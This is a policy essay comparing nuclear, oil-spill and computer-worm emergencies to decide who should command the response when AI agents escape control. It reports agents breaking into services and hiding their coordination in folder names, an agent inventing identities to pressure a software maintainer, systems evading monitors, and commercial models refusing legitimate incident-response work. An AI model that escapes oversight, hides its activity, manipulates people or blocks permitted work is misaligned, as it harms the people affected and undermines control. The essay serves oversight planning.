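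The best evidence for leaving the operator in charge comes from the next day. According to TEPCO, its crews were about to pump seawater into the Unit 1 reactor when the building exploded at around 15:36 and damaged the hoses. While the crews laid new ones, TEPCO learned at around 18:05 that the industry minister had ordered the injection. Pumping began at around 19:04. About twenty minutes later, TEPCO's liaison at the Prime Minister's office called to say that the office had not yet approved it.

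The company then told its site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, to stop the injection. He quietly told his staff to keep pumping before he announced a halt over the teleconference, and they did. A minister had ordered the injection, the Prime Minister's office was still considering it, and the reactor needed cooling in the meantime. Given what was known that evening, Yoshida's judgement was better than that of the people above him.

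It is less clear that this vindicates TEPCO. The company was formally in the lead, but its management relayed the instruction to stop, and Yoshida had to deceive headquarters to do the sensible thing. The episode supports giving authority to the people nearest the controls. An AI company could fail in the same way if its executives overruled an engineer who wanted to end a run, and Toyota's cord is a better remedy for that than declaring the company in charge.

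Critics also accused TEPCO of hesitating over seawater because the salt would ruin the reactor. TEPCO replies in *The Decision to Inject Seawater* that cooling was urgent and that seawater was the only choice once fresh water ran out. The timeline, which is TEPCO's own account, partly supports this, since the crews were preparing the hoses hours before they heard of the minister's order.

Relations between the company and the government then got much worse. By the early hours of 15 March, Prime Minister Naoto Kan believed that TEPCO meant to abandon the plant. TEPCO has maintained that it only wanted to move out people who weren't needed there. The two sides set up an integrated headquarters that morning, according to a later independent review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026). It was in TEPCO's head office in Tokyo, which had a teleconference link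 to the plant, so government officials could now hear the site's reports directly instead of waiting for TEPCO to pass them on.

The joint headquarters was a compromise. TEPCO's workers continued to operate the plant, as the nuclear principle requires, but the government no longer trusted the company to lead the response from a separate building. TEPCO also needed outside help. Members of Japan's armed forces were among those injured in the explosion at Unit 3 on 14 March, and two days later the plan was to drop water from a large army helicopter.

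Officials in TEPCO's offices could learn only what TEPCO knew, and sometimes that was too little. The government committee's interim report, in its chapter on the *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, describes an elaborate system for sharing information. Control-room staff phoned in their readings, colleagues wrote them on whiteboards, and a team leader announced them by microphone to Yoshida and over the teleconference to Tokyo. Yet the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident found that this system failed to pass on a vital judgement. The control-room operators were inclined to think that Unit 1's isolation condenser, an emergency cooling system, had stopped working, but the plant's emergency headquarters, in another building on the site, did not receive this as their shared view.

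A team at OpenAI had likewise seen its agents' message board weeks before the leaders of the July response knew that it existed. The argument from expertise assumes that what someone in the company knows will reach the person in charge, which didn't happen at either organisation.

The government committee also compared Daiichi with Fukushima Daini, a second TEPCO plant a few miles down the coast. Its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* says Daiichi's staff should have monitored one reactor's pressure and temperature continually and prepared another way of injecting water before the existing cooling failed. They took no such measurements until around 04:30 on 14 March. Daini's staff opened the relief valves in stages and brought in water by another route. The committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations* lists how Daiichi's staff handled alternative water injection at Unit 3 among the problems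 this comparison exposed.

Daini had the easier task because it had kept some outside power. TEPCO led the response at both plants, so comparing them can't show that someone else should have been in charge. The comparison does suggest that an operator-led response is only as good as the site's preparation, which people in a distant headquarters or a ministry may find hard to judge until it is tested.

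The evidence against TEPCO is clearest on what it told the public. For two months it described the condition of the three reactors as "core damage". The Associated Press reported that a panel of lawyers commissioned by TEPCO concluded the company knew the damage was far worse than that term implied. TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, had instructed his deputy not to use the word "meltdown" at news conferences. TEPCO did not need to control the public account in order to operate pumps and valves. A developer could likewise be the right party to stop an agent without being the right one to announce how serious the incident is.

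### Duties set in advance

The obvious objection to letting the developer lead is that it has just lost control of its system. Either its monitoring failed or its staff ignored the warnings, and the same people would now be in charge of the response. They may also be slow to admit how bad the situation is, as TEPCO was at Fukushima.

Defenders of a developer-led response can reply that others can set the developer's duties beforehand and make it practise them, so that less depends on its judgement or candour during an emergency. The IAEA requires this of nuclear operators. They must have procedures ready for regaining control of a reactor, with criteria set in advance for when to take protective action, and everyone with a role in the response must take part in regular exercises.

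According to the NRC's *Nuclear Facility Response*, a US nuclear plant that declares a general emergency, the highest of four levels, must recommend protective measures to the state or local government within 15 minutes. The NRC and the federal disaster agency also set requirements for the emergency exercises that operators and local governments carry out every two years while evaluators observe.

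OpenAI's 30-minute rule resembles the 15-minute one, but OpenAI wrote it for itself and can relax it if too many false alarms interrupt research. The plan also doesn't provide for outside evaluators to watch a drill. The reply would be convincing only if someone other than the developer set the deadline, tested whether staff meet it and had some way of finding out when they don't. A legal duty to keep a working shutdown capability would be a start. The developer would still lead, but under much the same conditions as a nuclear operator.

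Rehearsal has limits because people rehearse what they expect. The IAEA asks planners to consider "all reasonably foreseeable events", and OpenAI concedes that its agents' behaviour can take new forms that don't fit the usual categories of incident. The rule to pause unless the alarm is false handles such cases better than a detailed checklist because people can follow it without understanding what an agent is doing. Mistakenly pausing a test run wastes some computing time, but mistakenly pausing a model that hospitals or power companies rely on could do serious harm. The developer would need the substitutes that the IAPS framework recommends before adopting such a strict rule for that kind of model.

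Speed is also a poor reason to leave the restart to the developer, because once the agents have stopped, somebody outside the company can take a few days to check that the problem is fixed. OpenAI's failed restart in early July shows why that check is worth the delay. IAPS's 2023 list of corrections included a moratorium on bringing a model back until independent reviewers approve it, but OpenAI's plan leaves that approval to OpenAI itself.

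## The case for using the developer's help under outside command

A company that can stop its own agent quickly may still be the wrong one to decide when to restart it, what to tell the public, or how much disruption other people should put up with. In the second view of the developer's role, its engineers keep working on the problem, but someone outside the company makes those decisions. The national cyber agency in the Alder example did this when it took the company's help but overruled its advice.

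This goes further than the nuclear arrangement, in which the regulator normally leaves the operator to run the plant. Here the outside authority can direct work on the company's own equipment from the start. The United States handles oil spills this way, and the hardest test came in 2010, when a BP well leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

### How the United States runs an oil spill

The rules are in the National Contingency Plan, which dates from 1968 and was expanded by Congress after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill. *Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, a staff paper from the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, explains how the plan works.

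The company that leases the drilling site is the "responsible party". It must start cleaning up at once and pay for the damage and the government's costs. A federal on-scene coordinator, who is a Coast Guard officer for spills in coastal waters, has the final say. The company and the coordinator work with state officials in a joint headquarters called a unified command. In an ordinary spill, the coordinator may just supervise the company's work. If the spill seriously threatens public health or welfare, the coordinator must direct the whole response.

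The plan keeps the company involved because it probably understands its own facility best. The company will also have to pay in the end, and letting it spend the money directly is quicker than suing for it later. The plan leaves the question of blame to the courts.

Each operator must also name a "qualified individual" with full authority to carry out the clean-up. The law doesn't specify what this person should do if the clean-up conflicts with their duty to shareholders. One possible remedy, which the commission's staff mention but had not fully considered, is to give the job to an independent outsider who could deploy the company's people and equipment. An AI developer could appoint such a person fairly easily, since they would mainly need the authority to order engineers to end a run or open the logs.

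### Why the government kept BP on the job

On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out about 50 miles off Louisiana. The drilling rig above it, the Deepwater Horizon, exploded and sank, and 11 people died. The blowout preventer, a 53-foot stack of valves on the sea floor, failed to seal the well, and oil began escaping 5,000 feet below the surface.

Rear Admiral Mary Landry of the Coast Guard became the federal coordinator on 23 April. That day the unified command recognised BP's Houston offices as the command post for stopping the leak, according to the timeline both sides accepted in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2015). Federal officials were therefore supervising BP from inside BP's offices.

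The government had nobody better to do the work, according to *Stopping the Spill*, a second staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill. The paper is a draft based partly on confidential interviews. The Coast Guard knew how to deal with oil on the surface, but not at the bottom of the sea. The offshore drilling regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had at most five people in Houston, and one of them missed more than half of the engineering meetings he was supposed to attend, despite working over 80 hours a week. When senior officials asked two of the agency's employees what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company.

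BP also had money and equipment. One contractor recalled that if a team couldn't jump the queue at a machine shop, BP bought the shop. BP controlled the underwater robots too, so nobody could see or touch the well without its help.

Federal officials had to approve every operation, but their review was limited. BP drafted a procedure, officials in Houston checked it for hazards, and Landry gave final approval. The regulator's staff checked whether an operation was safe and within the rules, but left BP to judge whether it would work.

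In early May, for example, BP tried to lower a 98-ton steel dome over the main leak. It had told the Interior Department that the chance of success was "Medium/High", although a BP executive later said its engineers had put the chance at 50 percent at best. Others in the industry expected gas and cold seawater to form icy crystals that would clog the dome, and the crystals did clog it before it was in place. No federal official had properly reviewed BP's plan for dealing with them.

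The officials did make one useful demand early on. BP was preparing to drill a relief well, a slow but reliable way to plug the leaking well from below, and Interior Secretary Ken Salazar insisted on a second as a backup.

### The size of the leak

On 24 April the unified command announced that about 1,000 barrels of oil a day were escaping, according to *BP's Settlement With DOJ* (2012), a note by the law firm Skadden. The commission's staff describe this as BP's estimate. Four days later the government used work by its own ocean scientists to raise the estimate to 5,000, which remained the official figure until 27 May. Government scientists later concluded that the flow in early May had been about 60,000 barrels a day.

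BP disputed the later figures, telling the commission's staff that the government's total of 4.9 million barrels was 20 to 50 percent too high. In 2015 a federal judge found that 3.19 million barrels had spilled into the Gulf, according to GOMURC (2015), a regional research collaborative. Even that lower total, which excludes the oil BP's ships collected, averages nearly 37,000 barrels a day over 87 days, more than seven times the official estimate in May.

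The government's scientists were badly wrong too, so BP's dishonesty can't explain the whole error. But BP had a reason to prefer a low estimate, because US law sets the fine for a spill partly by the barrel. It also had better information than it let the public see. Doug Suttles, a senior BP executive, told the commission's staff that in early May nobody at BP believed the flow was above 13,000 to 14,000 barrels a day, a ceiling nearly three times the public figure.

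Outside scientists who wanted to measure the leak needed video or samples from the well, and some complained that BP controlled all access to the well. The commission's staff suggest that the government should have relied on its own or independent scientists to estimate the size of the leak, because BP's liability depended on it.

Working side by side also made it less clear who was responsible for the estimate. The first figure came out in the unified command's name, so the government shared the embarrassment. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) reproduces an extract in which the staff write that the low figures made the government look either "not fully competent" or not fully candid.

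### The failed top kill

The flow mattered most in late May, when BP tried a "top kill", which involves pumping heavy drilling mud into the top of a well fast enough to force the oil back down. BP combined it with a "junk shot" of rubber and golf balls, meant to clog the gaps where oil was escaping.

Whether the mud can stop the oil depends on how hard the oil is pushing up. Paul Tooms, BP's vice president of engineering, told the commission's staff that at the planned pumping rates the method was unlikely to work against a flow of more than 15,000 barrels a day. Engineers from the government's national laboratories had used the official estimate of 5,000 in their models.

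On 26 May, the day pumping began, a BP engineer told a senior official that the limit was 13,000. The official replied that a new government estimate, due shortly, would have a lower bound somewhere between 12,000 and 25,000. The engineer thought there might be some margin, and the operation went ahead. BP made six attempts over three days, by the court's count, and all failed. If the later figure of 60,000 is right, the flow was about four times what Tooms thought BP could overcome.

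BP explained the failure differently. It suspected that pressure had broken safety discs in the side of the well and that the mud had leaked into the rock. If so, sealing the top might force oil out through the sea floor, where nobody could contain it. The government's scientists doubted parts of this analysis but thought the danger plausible, so both sides gave up on closing the well and concentrated on collecting the oil. Several of those scientists later decided that the flow had probably been too strong. The low estimate may therefore have encouraged a hopeless operation and then made its failure look like a sign of a broken well.

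It is much harder to show that BP's secrecy made the spill last longer. According to the oil trade publication E&P, the judge found that it hadn't, and that BP had not been grossly negligent in planning how to stop the leak. The timeline partly supports this. In early July, BP was still testing the cap that eventually closed the well, and by 26 May at least one senior official knew that the flow might be too high for the top kill. But the same official thought that BP could have chosen its methods better if it had spent a fraction of the top kill's cost on measuring the flow.

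### Closer review and the capping of the well

On the night of 28 May BP's engineers met, partly behind closed doors, to work out what had gone wrong. The drilling regulator's regional director, Lars Herbst, and a Coast Guard admiral, Kevin Cook, walked into one of these meetings and said they had a right to be there. The BP staff were surprised because officials hadn't insisted on this before, although the government had been formally in charge for five weeks.

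President Obama had also asked Energy Secretary Steven Chu, a Nobel laureate in physics, to assemble a team of scientists, which first met BP in Houston on 12 May. But the contingency plan gave the Energy Department no role, and nobody was sure how the team fitted into the response. Engineers from the national laboratories worked on the eighteenth floor of BP's building and the regulators on the third. One regulator who was there until early July never dealt with the laboratory team. BP supplied data on request but volunteered little, so officials had to know what to ask for.

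Supervision became much closer in June. From 19 June BP had to submit each planned containment step for review, along with drawings and the limits of its equipment. Chu's advisers questioned BP's assumptions and made it prepare for worst cases.

Tooms complained that this slowed the work. Some government scientists also found the advisers distracting at times. One official described teams from three national laboratories trying to interpret a pressure gauge that had probably frozen.

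The closer supervision proved its worth in July, when BP fitted a tight cap with its own valves to the top of the well. Nobody knew whether the well could withstand being closed. Before BP shut the valves, the two sides agreed how long they would stay shut at each pressure:

- Above 7,500 pounds per square inch, a leak into the rock was unlikely, and the test could run for 48 hours.
- Between 6,000 and 7,500, the result was uncertain, and the test could run for 24 hours.
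- Below 6,000, the well was probably badly damaged, and BP had to reopen it within six hours.

BP closed the cap on 15 July and the oil stopped. The pressure settled at just over 6,600, in the uncertain range. Chu's scientific advisers met that afternoon and agreed that oil was leaking into the rock and that BP should reopen the well. BP disagreed and appealed to Herbst, who looked at the data and thought the well could stay shut overnight. Cook then reminded everyone that the agreed rules allowed 24 hours.

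That night Paul Hsieh, a government scientist in California, worked from a Houston colleague's phone photo of the pressure readings. BP had warned staff against sharing the results because they were "market sensitive". Hsieh built a model of the oil reservoir that explained the low pressure without a serious leak. BP presented its own explanation the next morning and also argued for keeping the well closed. The cap stayed shut, though people who were there disagree about which presentation counted for more.

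BP was right that day and the government's advisers were wrong. If the advisers had been in command without BP, they would probably have restarted the spill. But taking BP's word would also have been reckless, since a mistake could have released much of a 110-million-barrel reservoir through the sea floor. The rule agreed in advance gave everyone a night to think, and Hsieh used that night to check BP's conclusion independently. His model relied on a flow of 55,000 barrels a day, so the government needed an honest figure for the leak even to know that it was safe to keep the well closed.

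In January 2013 BP pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over that figure. This was one of 14 charges it admitted, 11 of which were for the deaths on the rig. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*, the company admitted that a senior executive had withheld documents from a congressional inquiry and manipulated estimates to make the flow look smaller, while BP's engineers were producing much higher ones. The $4 billion penalty covered all 14 charges.

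Skadden identifies the executive as BP's second-ranking representative in the unified command. BP entered the plea, which did not decide whether he was personally guilty. The plea shows that a company can work under government command and still mislead the public about the most important number in the response. The punishment may deter other companies, but it came two and a half years after the top kill, too late to help anyone plan it.

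### What researchers propose for AI

The proposals for AI share the idea of preparing in advance, but they are less definite about who gives the orders. In a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. They want developers to write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly. They ask governments to agree with developers on how to recognise a loss of control, consider making incident reports mandatory, and protect employees who raise the alarm. They also want developers, government departments and public AI safety institutes to coordinate better across sectors and borders.

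All of this would help a commander, particularly the protection for employees. With it, BP's employees might have revealed the company's higher estimates sooner. But coordination doesn't always settle disagreements between the parties. Everyone in Houston was in contact on 15 July, and someone still had to decide whether to open the well.

China already has a general emergency system that AI could fit into. Its law divides an emergency into four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. A national plan from February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes that regulators require developers to maintain frontier safety policies. In these policies, a company commits in advance to specific safeguards if its models develop specific dangerous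 capabilities.

They place these policies in the first two phases and compare them to rules for fire-resistant buildings rather than to fire escapes. That leaves open who would direct a developer in the response phase. Still, thresholds set in advance can help a commander later, as the pressure limits did in the Gulf.

A commander also has to hear about the incident in time. Zhang and colleagues compare reporting deadlines elsewhere. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. Hugging Face's timeline of the July intrusion covers about four and a half days. Under a five-day deadline,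 the commander might have learned of the intrusion only after it was over, even if OpenAI had recognised it immediately.

In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis, about a fast-moving loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that existing monitoring and response arrangements lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. That gap is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't settle whether the laboratory or an outsider should have been in charge.

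### Where the oil spill comparison breaks down

The oil well didn't react to the people monitoring it or trying to stop it, so engineers could learn from each failure and take pressure readings at face value. An AI agent might read the response plan, hide some of its activity, or behave well only while it thinks someone is monitoring it. In IST's *Q&A* (2026) about its warning levels, one of the researchers says that at level 4 a system may already be working against the safety mechanisms meant to control it. Such a system could influence the readings, which would make thresholds like those in the July pressure test much less reliable.

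The agents in OpenAI's case were a milder problem, and a coordinator could have treated their logs as fairly good evidence. Even so, the agents moved far faster than any government did in 2010. The commission's staff judged that it took until late May, more than a month after the blowout, to set up effective oversight of BP.

The government could also call on petroleum engineers. Few worked for the regulator, but Chu's team included a former head of petroleum engineering at Berkeley, and other oil companies had drilled similar wells. Exxon and Shell raised concerns about the July test that neither BP nor the government had considered, and Chu's team delayed the test for a day to check them.

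Rival AI companies could probably offer similar general expertise, though they would know less about how a particular model came to behave as it does. They would also have their own interests. During the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP thought its competitors had a conflict of interest, and some officials agreed. One industry participant told the spill commission's staff that people giving advice worried about legal liability, and that he rarely saw the confidential data he needed to advise properly.

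A coordinator would have an easier job with AI in one respect, because a developer can often stop the copies on its own machines in minutes, whereas BP couldn't just turn off the well. The developer could have standing orders to stop them immediately and leave the coordinator to decide when to restart, which would remove much of the delay that worries supporters of a developer-led response. The coordinator would then need an independent count of the running copies, stolen passwords and compromised accounts, which are the nearest equivalent to the flow of oil, but in July 2026 almost all of those counts came from OpenAI.

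### Who could take command

No government body took command in July 2026. IST lists the official reactions it knew of in early August: a congressional subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. These steps could help establish what happened, but they would not have stopped an agent.

In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security is the most obvious candidate to take command. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana notes that the presidential directive that applied to the 2010 spill made the department's secretary the lead federal official for managing domestic incidents. The department would need AI specialists, as the Coast Guard needed Chu's scientists, and the national laboratories could supply some of them. These specialists should have a formal role from the start, so that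 everyone already knows during the emergency who may ask the developer for what. Whether the department could lawfully order a developer to open its logs or stop a model is a separate question.

Britain's AI Security Institute has more of the technical skill, since it already tests leading companies' models. But it is an evaluator, and in August 2026 it reported that agents had misbehaved during its own cyber tests. It said one agent had invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. IST praises the institute's report as the fullest of the recent disclosures. Still, because the institute was running the test, it would have been investigating itself in a worse incident of that kind, and someone else would have had to take charge.

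China can build on its existing emergency system, but Zhang and colleagues write that much of the technical work remains to be done. Other countries also have much of this work left to do. A government could name a coordinator immediately, but without a trained team that official would be in much the same position as Landry in early May 2010, approving plans that only the company's engineers could judge.

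## The case for containment that does not need the developer

A coordinator who can only approve what the developer's engineers suggest has no plan if those engineers don't help. In the third view of the developer's role, other people should be able to stop a dangerous system without the developer.

A developer might not help when needed. It could be slow, as OpenAI was in July, or unwilling, perhaps because its lawyers have told the staff to say nothing. It may have gone bankrupt, in which case the engineers have left and nobody knows where the logs are. It may also be in a country whose government won't pressure it.

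The most awkward case is when a developer wants to help but can no longer trust its own computers. If the agents that took over OpenAI's package server had also altered the logs, the company's engineers might have given confident answers based on false records.

In engineering, a single point of failure is a part whose failure stops everything. The usual remedy is a backup that won't fail for the same reason. A second response team inside the same company wouldn't count, because a bankruptcy, a lawyer's instruction or a compromised network would stop both teams.

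The Morris worm of 1988 is a good test of this argument. Its author tried to help stop it, but his help arrived too late.

### The Morris worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released one onto the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, describes how he lost control of the worm.

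The worm could enter a machine through a flaw in the mail program sendmail, a flaw in the user-information service finger, trusted logins between machines, or guessed passwords. Morris didn't want it to slow anyone's computer, so each copy checked whether the machine already had one. He also worried that administrators would block the worm by faking a "yes", so he made it copy itself anyway every seventh time. He had badly underestimated how often the worm would reach machines that already had a copy, and copies built up until the machines crashed.

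Morris couldn't stop the worm himself because every copy ran on somebody else's computer and he hadn't written a stop command. Like a developer whose model's weights have leaked, he could offer only information.

He contacted Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list at 3:34 on Thursday morning. The warning gave three steps for stopping the worm and ended, "Hope this helps, but more, I hope it is a hoax" (Spafford, 1991, *The Internet Worm Incident*).

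The message then got stuck in the overloaded network. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an account by two members of the MIT team that analyzed the worm, reports delays of 20 hours and then another six. The routing record printed in the paper suggests the total delay was longer, since it shows the message reaching MIT just before six on Saturday morning, about 50 hours after Sudduth sent it.

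By then the university teams had worked out everything in it for themselves. Staff at Berkeley noticed an unusual load on a machine soon after ten on Wednesday night, and within two hours they had identified two of the ways the worm spread. Just before six the next morning, Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent out a fix for sendmail. He also suggested that administrators rename the compiler and the loader, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run. The worm had to compile part of itself on each new machine, so renaming them blocked it even if it got in by a route nobody had found yet.

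The finger flaw was such a route, and it took much longer to find. Edward Wang at Berkeley found it around eight on Thursday morning, but his colleagues didn't read his email for more than 12 hours. Meanwhile, staff at Purdue University discovered that machines with the repaired sendmail were catching the worm again. People at MIT and Purdue independently identified the flaw about six that evening, more than 14 hours after Sudduth had posted the answer. Bostic sent out a repair, but the network garbled it, and many sites had to wait until Friday.

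So Morris's information could have saved about half a day. That would have mattered, since the court put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site. But defenders had effective measures before anyone fully understood the program. The MIT team finished turning it back into readable code at about five on Friday morning, and the Berkeley team finished four hours later.

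The analysts also wasted time on questions that Morris could probably have answered in a sentence. The code contained the address of a machine at Berkeley called ernie, and none of them knew why. One of the MIT team searched a large amount of recorded network traffic to establish that the worm wasn't sending anything there. A programming mistake had disabled the code meant to do so.

Morris was unavailable afterwards too. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) reports that he declined, on his lawyer's advice, to speak to the university's investigators. They were still able to conclude from files in his computer account, telephone records and other universities' technical reports that he had written the worm and worked alone, but they could only guess at his motive.

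The comparison is limited because the worm was a small program that never changed. Every infected machine held a copy, and a few good programmers could analyze its code in a night. An AI agent can switch methods when one stops working, as OpenAI's agents did when they moved their message board into folder names. Its victims may never obtain a copy of the model, and they would learn far less from a model's weights than from a program's code.

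That makes measures like Bostic's more important, because defenders can take away something an agent needs once it is inside, even if they can't predict how it will get in.

### Hugging Face's choice of model

Hugging Face also contained an attack without help from the people behind it, but it nearly had to depend on other AI developers. It first tried to analyze the attack log with leading language models that run on their developers' servers. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because, as Hugging Face put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

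The first disclosure did not name these models. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and said they had "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems.

Anthropic had nothing to do with the attack, but its safeguards delayed the response. A plan that does not rely on the dangerous system's developer can still fail if the defenders' tools belong to another developer. It would be worse if the same company made both the system and the tools, because a victim might then need permission from the company whose agent had attacked it.

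Hugging Face concluded that defenders should choose and vet a capable model before an incident and be able to run it themselves. It added that this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Providers could also approve security teams in advance and relax the safeguards for them. That would help in most cases, but a provider could still withdraw the approval or have an outage during an incident.

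Open-weight models also have drawbacks here. Anyone can remove their safeguards, so attackers can use them too, and not every victim has the hardware to run a large model. A commenter on the disclosure pointed out that Hugging Face had computing power to spare and asked what a smaller company should do.

ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder and chief executive, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences and to release the details of the attack so that others could study them. Only OpenAI could supply the details, though in principle anyone could have provided the computing power.

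### What other companies can cut off

An AI system needs computers, network connections and electricity, and the developer rarely owns all of these. Gruetzemacher calls such needs "survival dependencies" and lists five: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. He puts them roughly in order of how much harm shutting them down would do to everyone else. Robots and factories matter mainly for a much more capable system that has to maintain itself. For agents like those of July 2026, the useful targets are data centres, networks and power.

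The owners of the attacked systems can act first, without anyone's permission. They can fix the flaw and replace the passwords, as Hugging Face did. This takes modest effort but protects only their own systems.

Cloud companies can do more, since they can stop a customer's machines or close a whole region. Amazon, for example, could shut down any copy of a model on its Bedrock service without asking the developer. But a cloud company has to know which customer to stop, and it may not be able to see what its customers are running. It also can't stop a system on the developer's own machines, where OpenAI's agents were running in July.

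Chip makers generally have less control, because they can't switch off a chip after selling it. Gruetzemacher suggests building a check into the hardware of autonomous robots so that they stop working unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation from a system under human control. The same design might work for AI chips, but it wouldn't affect chips already in use, and whoever issued the codes would become a very attractive target for hackers, including an AI.

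Network operators can block an address or disconnect a site without touching the computers there. The server address and storage account that Hugging Face found in July would have let a network operator and the storage company cut the agents off from some of their equipment, even if OpenAI had never responded. The agents might have found another route, since they already had access to other people's accounts.

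Disconnection also hinders the people responding to the incident. During the Morris worm, the US Defense Communications Agency closed the gateways between the military network and the main research network for almost a day, and many universities cut themselves off too. Spafford notes that these quarantines slowed the spread of repairs, which travelled over the same network as the worm. MIT and Berkeley never cut their outside connections, and could also telephone each other. Many telephone calls now travel over the internet, so responders would need to arrange a separate channel beforehand.

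### How far a government could go

A government can order all of these companies to act at once. It also has to decide how much damage to accept, and Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into three classes by how drastic the response needs to be:

- Class 0 calls for measures that affect one facility at most, such as isolating some machines or closing a single data centre. They cost outsiders little, but they work only while the system is in one place.
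- Class 1 calls for closing groups of data centres, cutting or dividing networks, and disabling robots. If this lasted for days it could disrupt supply chains across a country or beyond. It also depends on the system running on equipment that the authorities can find and control.
- Class 2 calls for an emergency shutdown of power and production. This could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Leaders would want to be nearly certain of the danger first, and they probably couldn't be certain in time.

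He doubts a response would move smoothly up this scale. A system that has left its first data centre has probably reached many others, so the authorities may have to go straight from closing one site to restricting many.

Gruetzemacher proposes deciding when to move up a class by setting a damage threshold for each one, roughly equal to the damage that its containment measures would cause. The principle is sensible, but counting only the damage so far would be a mistake. An agent that is still collecting passwords may have done little harm on the day when it would be easiest to stop. The authorities would have to compare the known damage from a shutdown with a guess, possibly a very poor one, about what the agent will do next.

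A country can close only its own data centres, so a system that has spread abroad will keep running there unless other governments cooperate. Gruetzemacher concedes that he says little about this problem in his framework.

### RAND's three global options

A 2025 study by Vermeer for the research organisation RAND looked at what could stop an AI that had already spread around the world. According to Gruetzemacher's summary, the three options are other AI systems, an internet shutdown, and an electromagnetic pulse.

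The first option comes in two forms. A "hunter/killer" AI would search computers for the rogue system and destroy it. "Digital vermin" would multiply quickly and use up the computing resources the rogue system needs, which might also expose the system.

The hunter would probably need as much freedom as the system it was chasing, so responders could end up with two systems out of control. Vermeer was unsure whether the vermin could compete with a capable opponent. Gruetzemacher would reserve both for the clean-up, because neither can immediately cut off what an AI depends on. All of this is hypothetical, and nobody planning for the next few years should count on it.

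Shutting down the internet would stop copies in different places from coordinating. Vermeer considers a complete global shutdown particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher replies that partial disruption might still help, though the system would probably keep spreading through whatever remained connected. Copies on local machines would also keep running. The shutdown would do enormous harm, because payments, deliveries and much of medicine rely on the internet.

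The last option is to explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth, which produces a pulse strong enough to damage power grids and electronics over a very wide area. It needs no cooperation from the developer, the cloud companies or anyone else on the ground. But it would do much the same harm as a Class 2 shutdown, with no way to switch everything back on. It might also fail to contain the system, since a copy of the weights on a well-shielded or distant computer could survive.

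The measures that depend least on other people's cooperation are therefore also the least selective, which is a good reason to prepare the smaller ones properly. Gruetzemacher wants large power systems to keep a physical off switch that no software can override, and he wants automatic cut-offs that disconnect a system by default if someone tampers with them. He also recommends planning how to supply food and medicine during a long shutdown. Leaders are more likely to order a shutdown when they need one if they know that people will be able to eat.

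### Shutting down more than necessary

The main objection is that outsiders often won't know where the copies are. The developer's records may show that an agent is running on ten particular servers. Without those records, responders may know only that it is somewhere among 400 servers, and have to shut them all down.

Suppose that shutting down a server costs its users $10,000 a day, and that the agent is likely to do $1 million of damage a day. Closing ten servers costs $100,000 a day, which is clearly worth it. If missing records mean the authorities have to close 400 servers instead, the cost rises to $4 million a day, and under Gruetzemacher's rule they should wait until the expected damage is four times as high. Missing records can therefore delay a shutdown as well as make it broader than necessary.

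Both kinds of waste occurred in 1988. The research institute SRI shut down more than 120 machines and found that between a third and a half of them had the worm. At least half were clean, although some of those might have caught it if left running. At MIT, two graduate students switched off network equipment in their laboratory around eight on Thursday morning. This drew complaints from people whose computers didn't run Unix and so couldn't catch the worm. About three hours later, the students turned the equipment back on and unplugged only the Unix machines.

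Outsiders can also narrow a shutdown, as the MIT case shows. The students learned what was known about the worm by telephoning Berkeley, without Morris's involvement. In July 2026, Hugging Face likewise traced thousands of the agents' actions through records on an outside server. Shutting down too much does much less harm if it lasts an hour rather than a week, so responders can also start with an easily reversible step, such as blocking network traffic to all 400 servers, and reconnect each one after checking it.

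The developer's records may not show where every copy of the system is. OpenAI took nine days to find the last running checkpoint of its model family on its own machines. A developer may have no records of copies that someone has stolen or downloaded.

The objection is stronger when the question is whether an incident is over. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that outside researchers couldn't fully assess what had gone wrong without more information from the company. OpenAI's records also revealed the agents' break-ins at four other services. Outsiders without such records may stop a system but then not dare to lift the restrictions. More than three weeks after the Morris worm, some administrators still kept their sites offline because they doubted that the sites were safe, and the last infection attempts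 came in early December.

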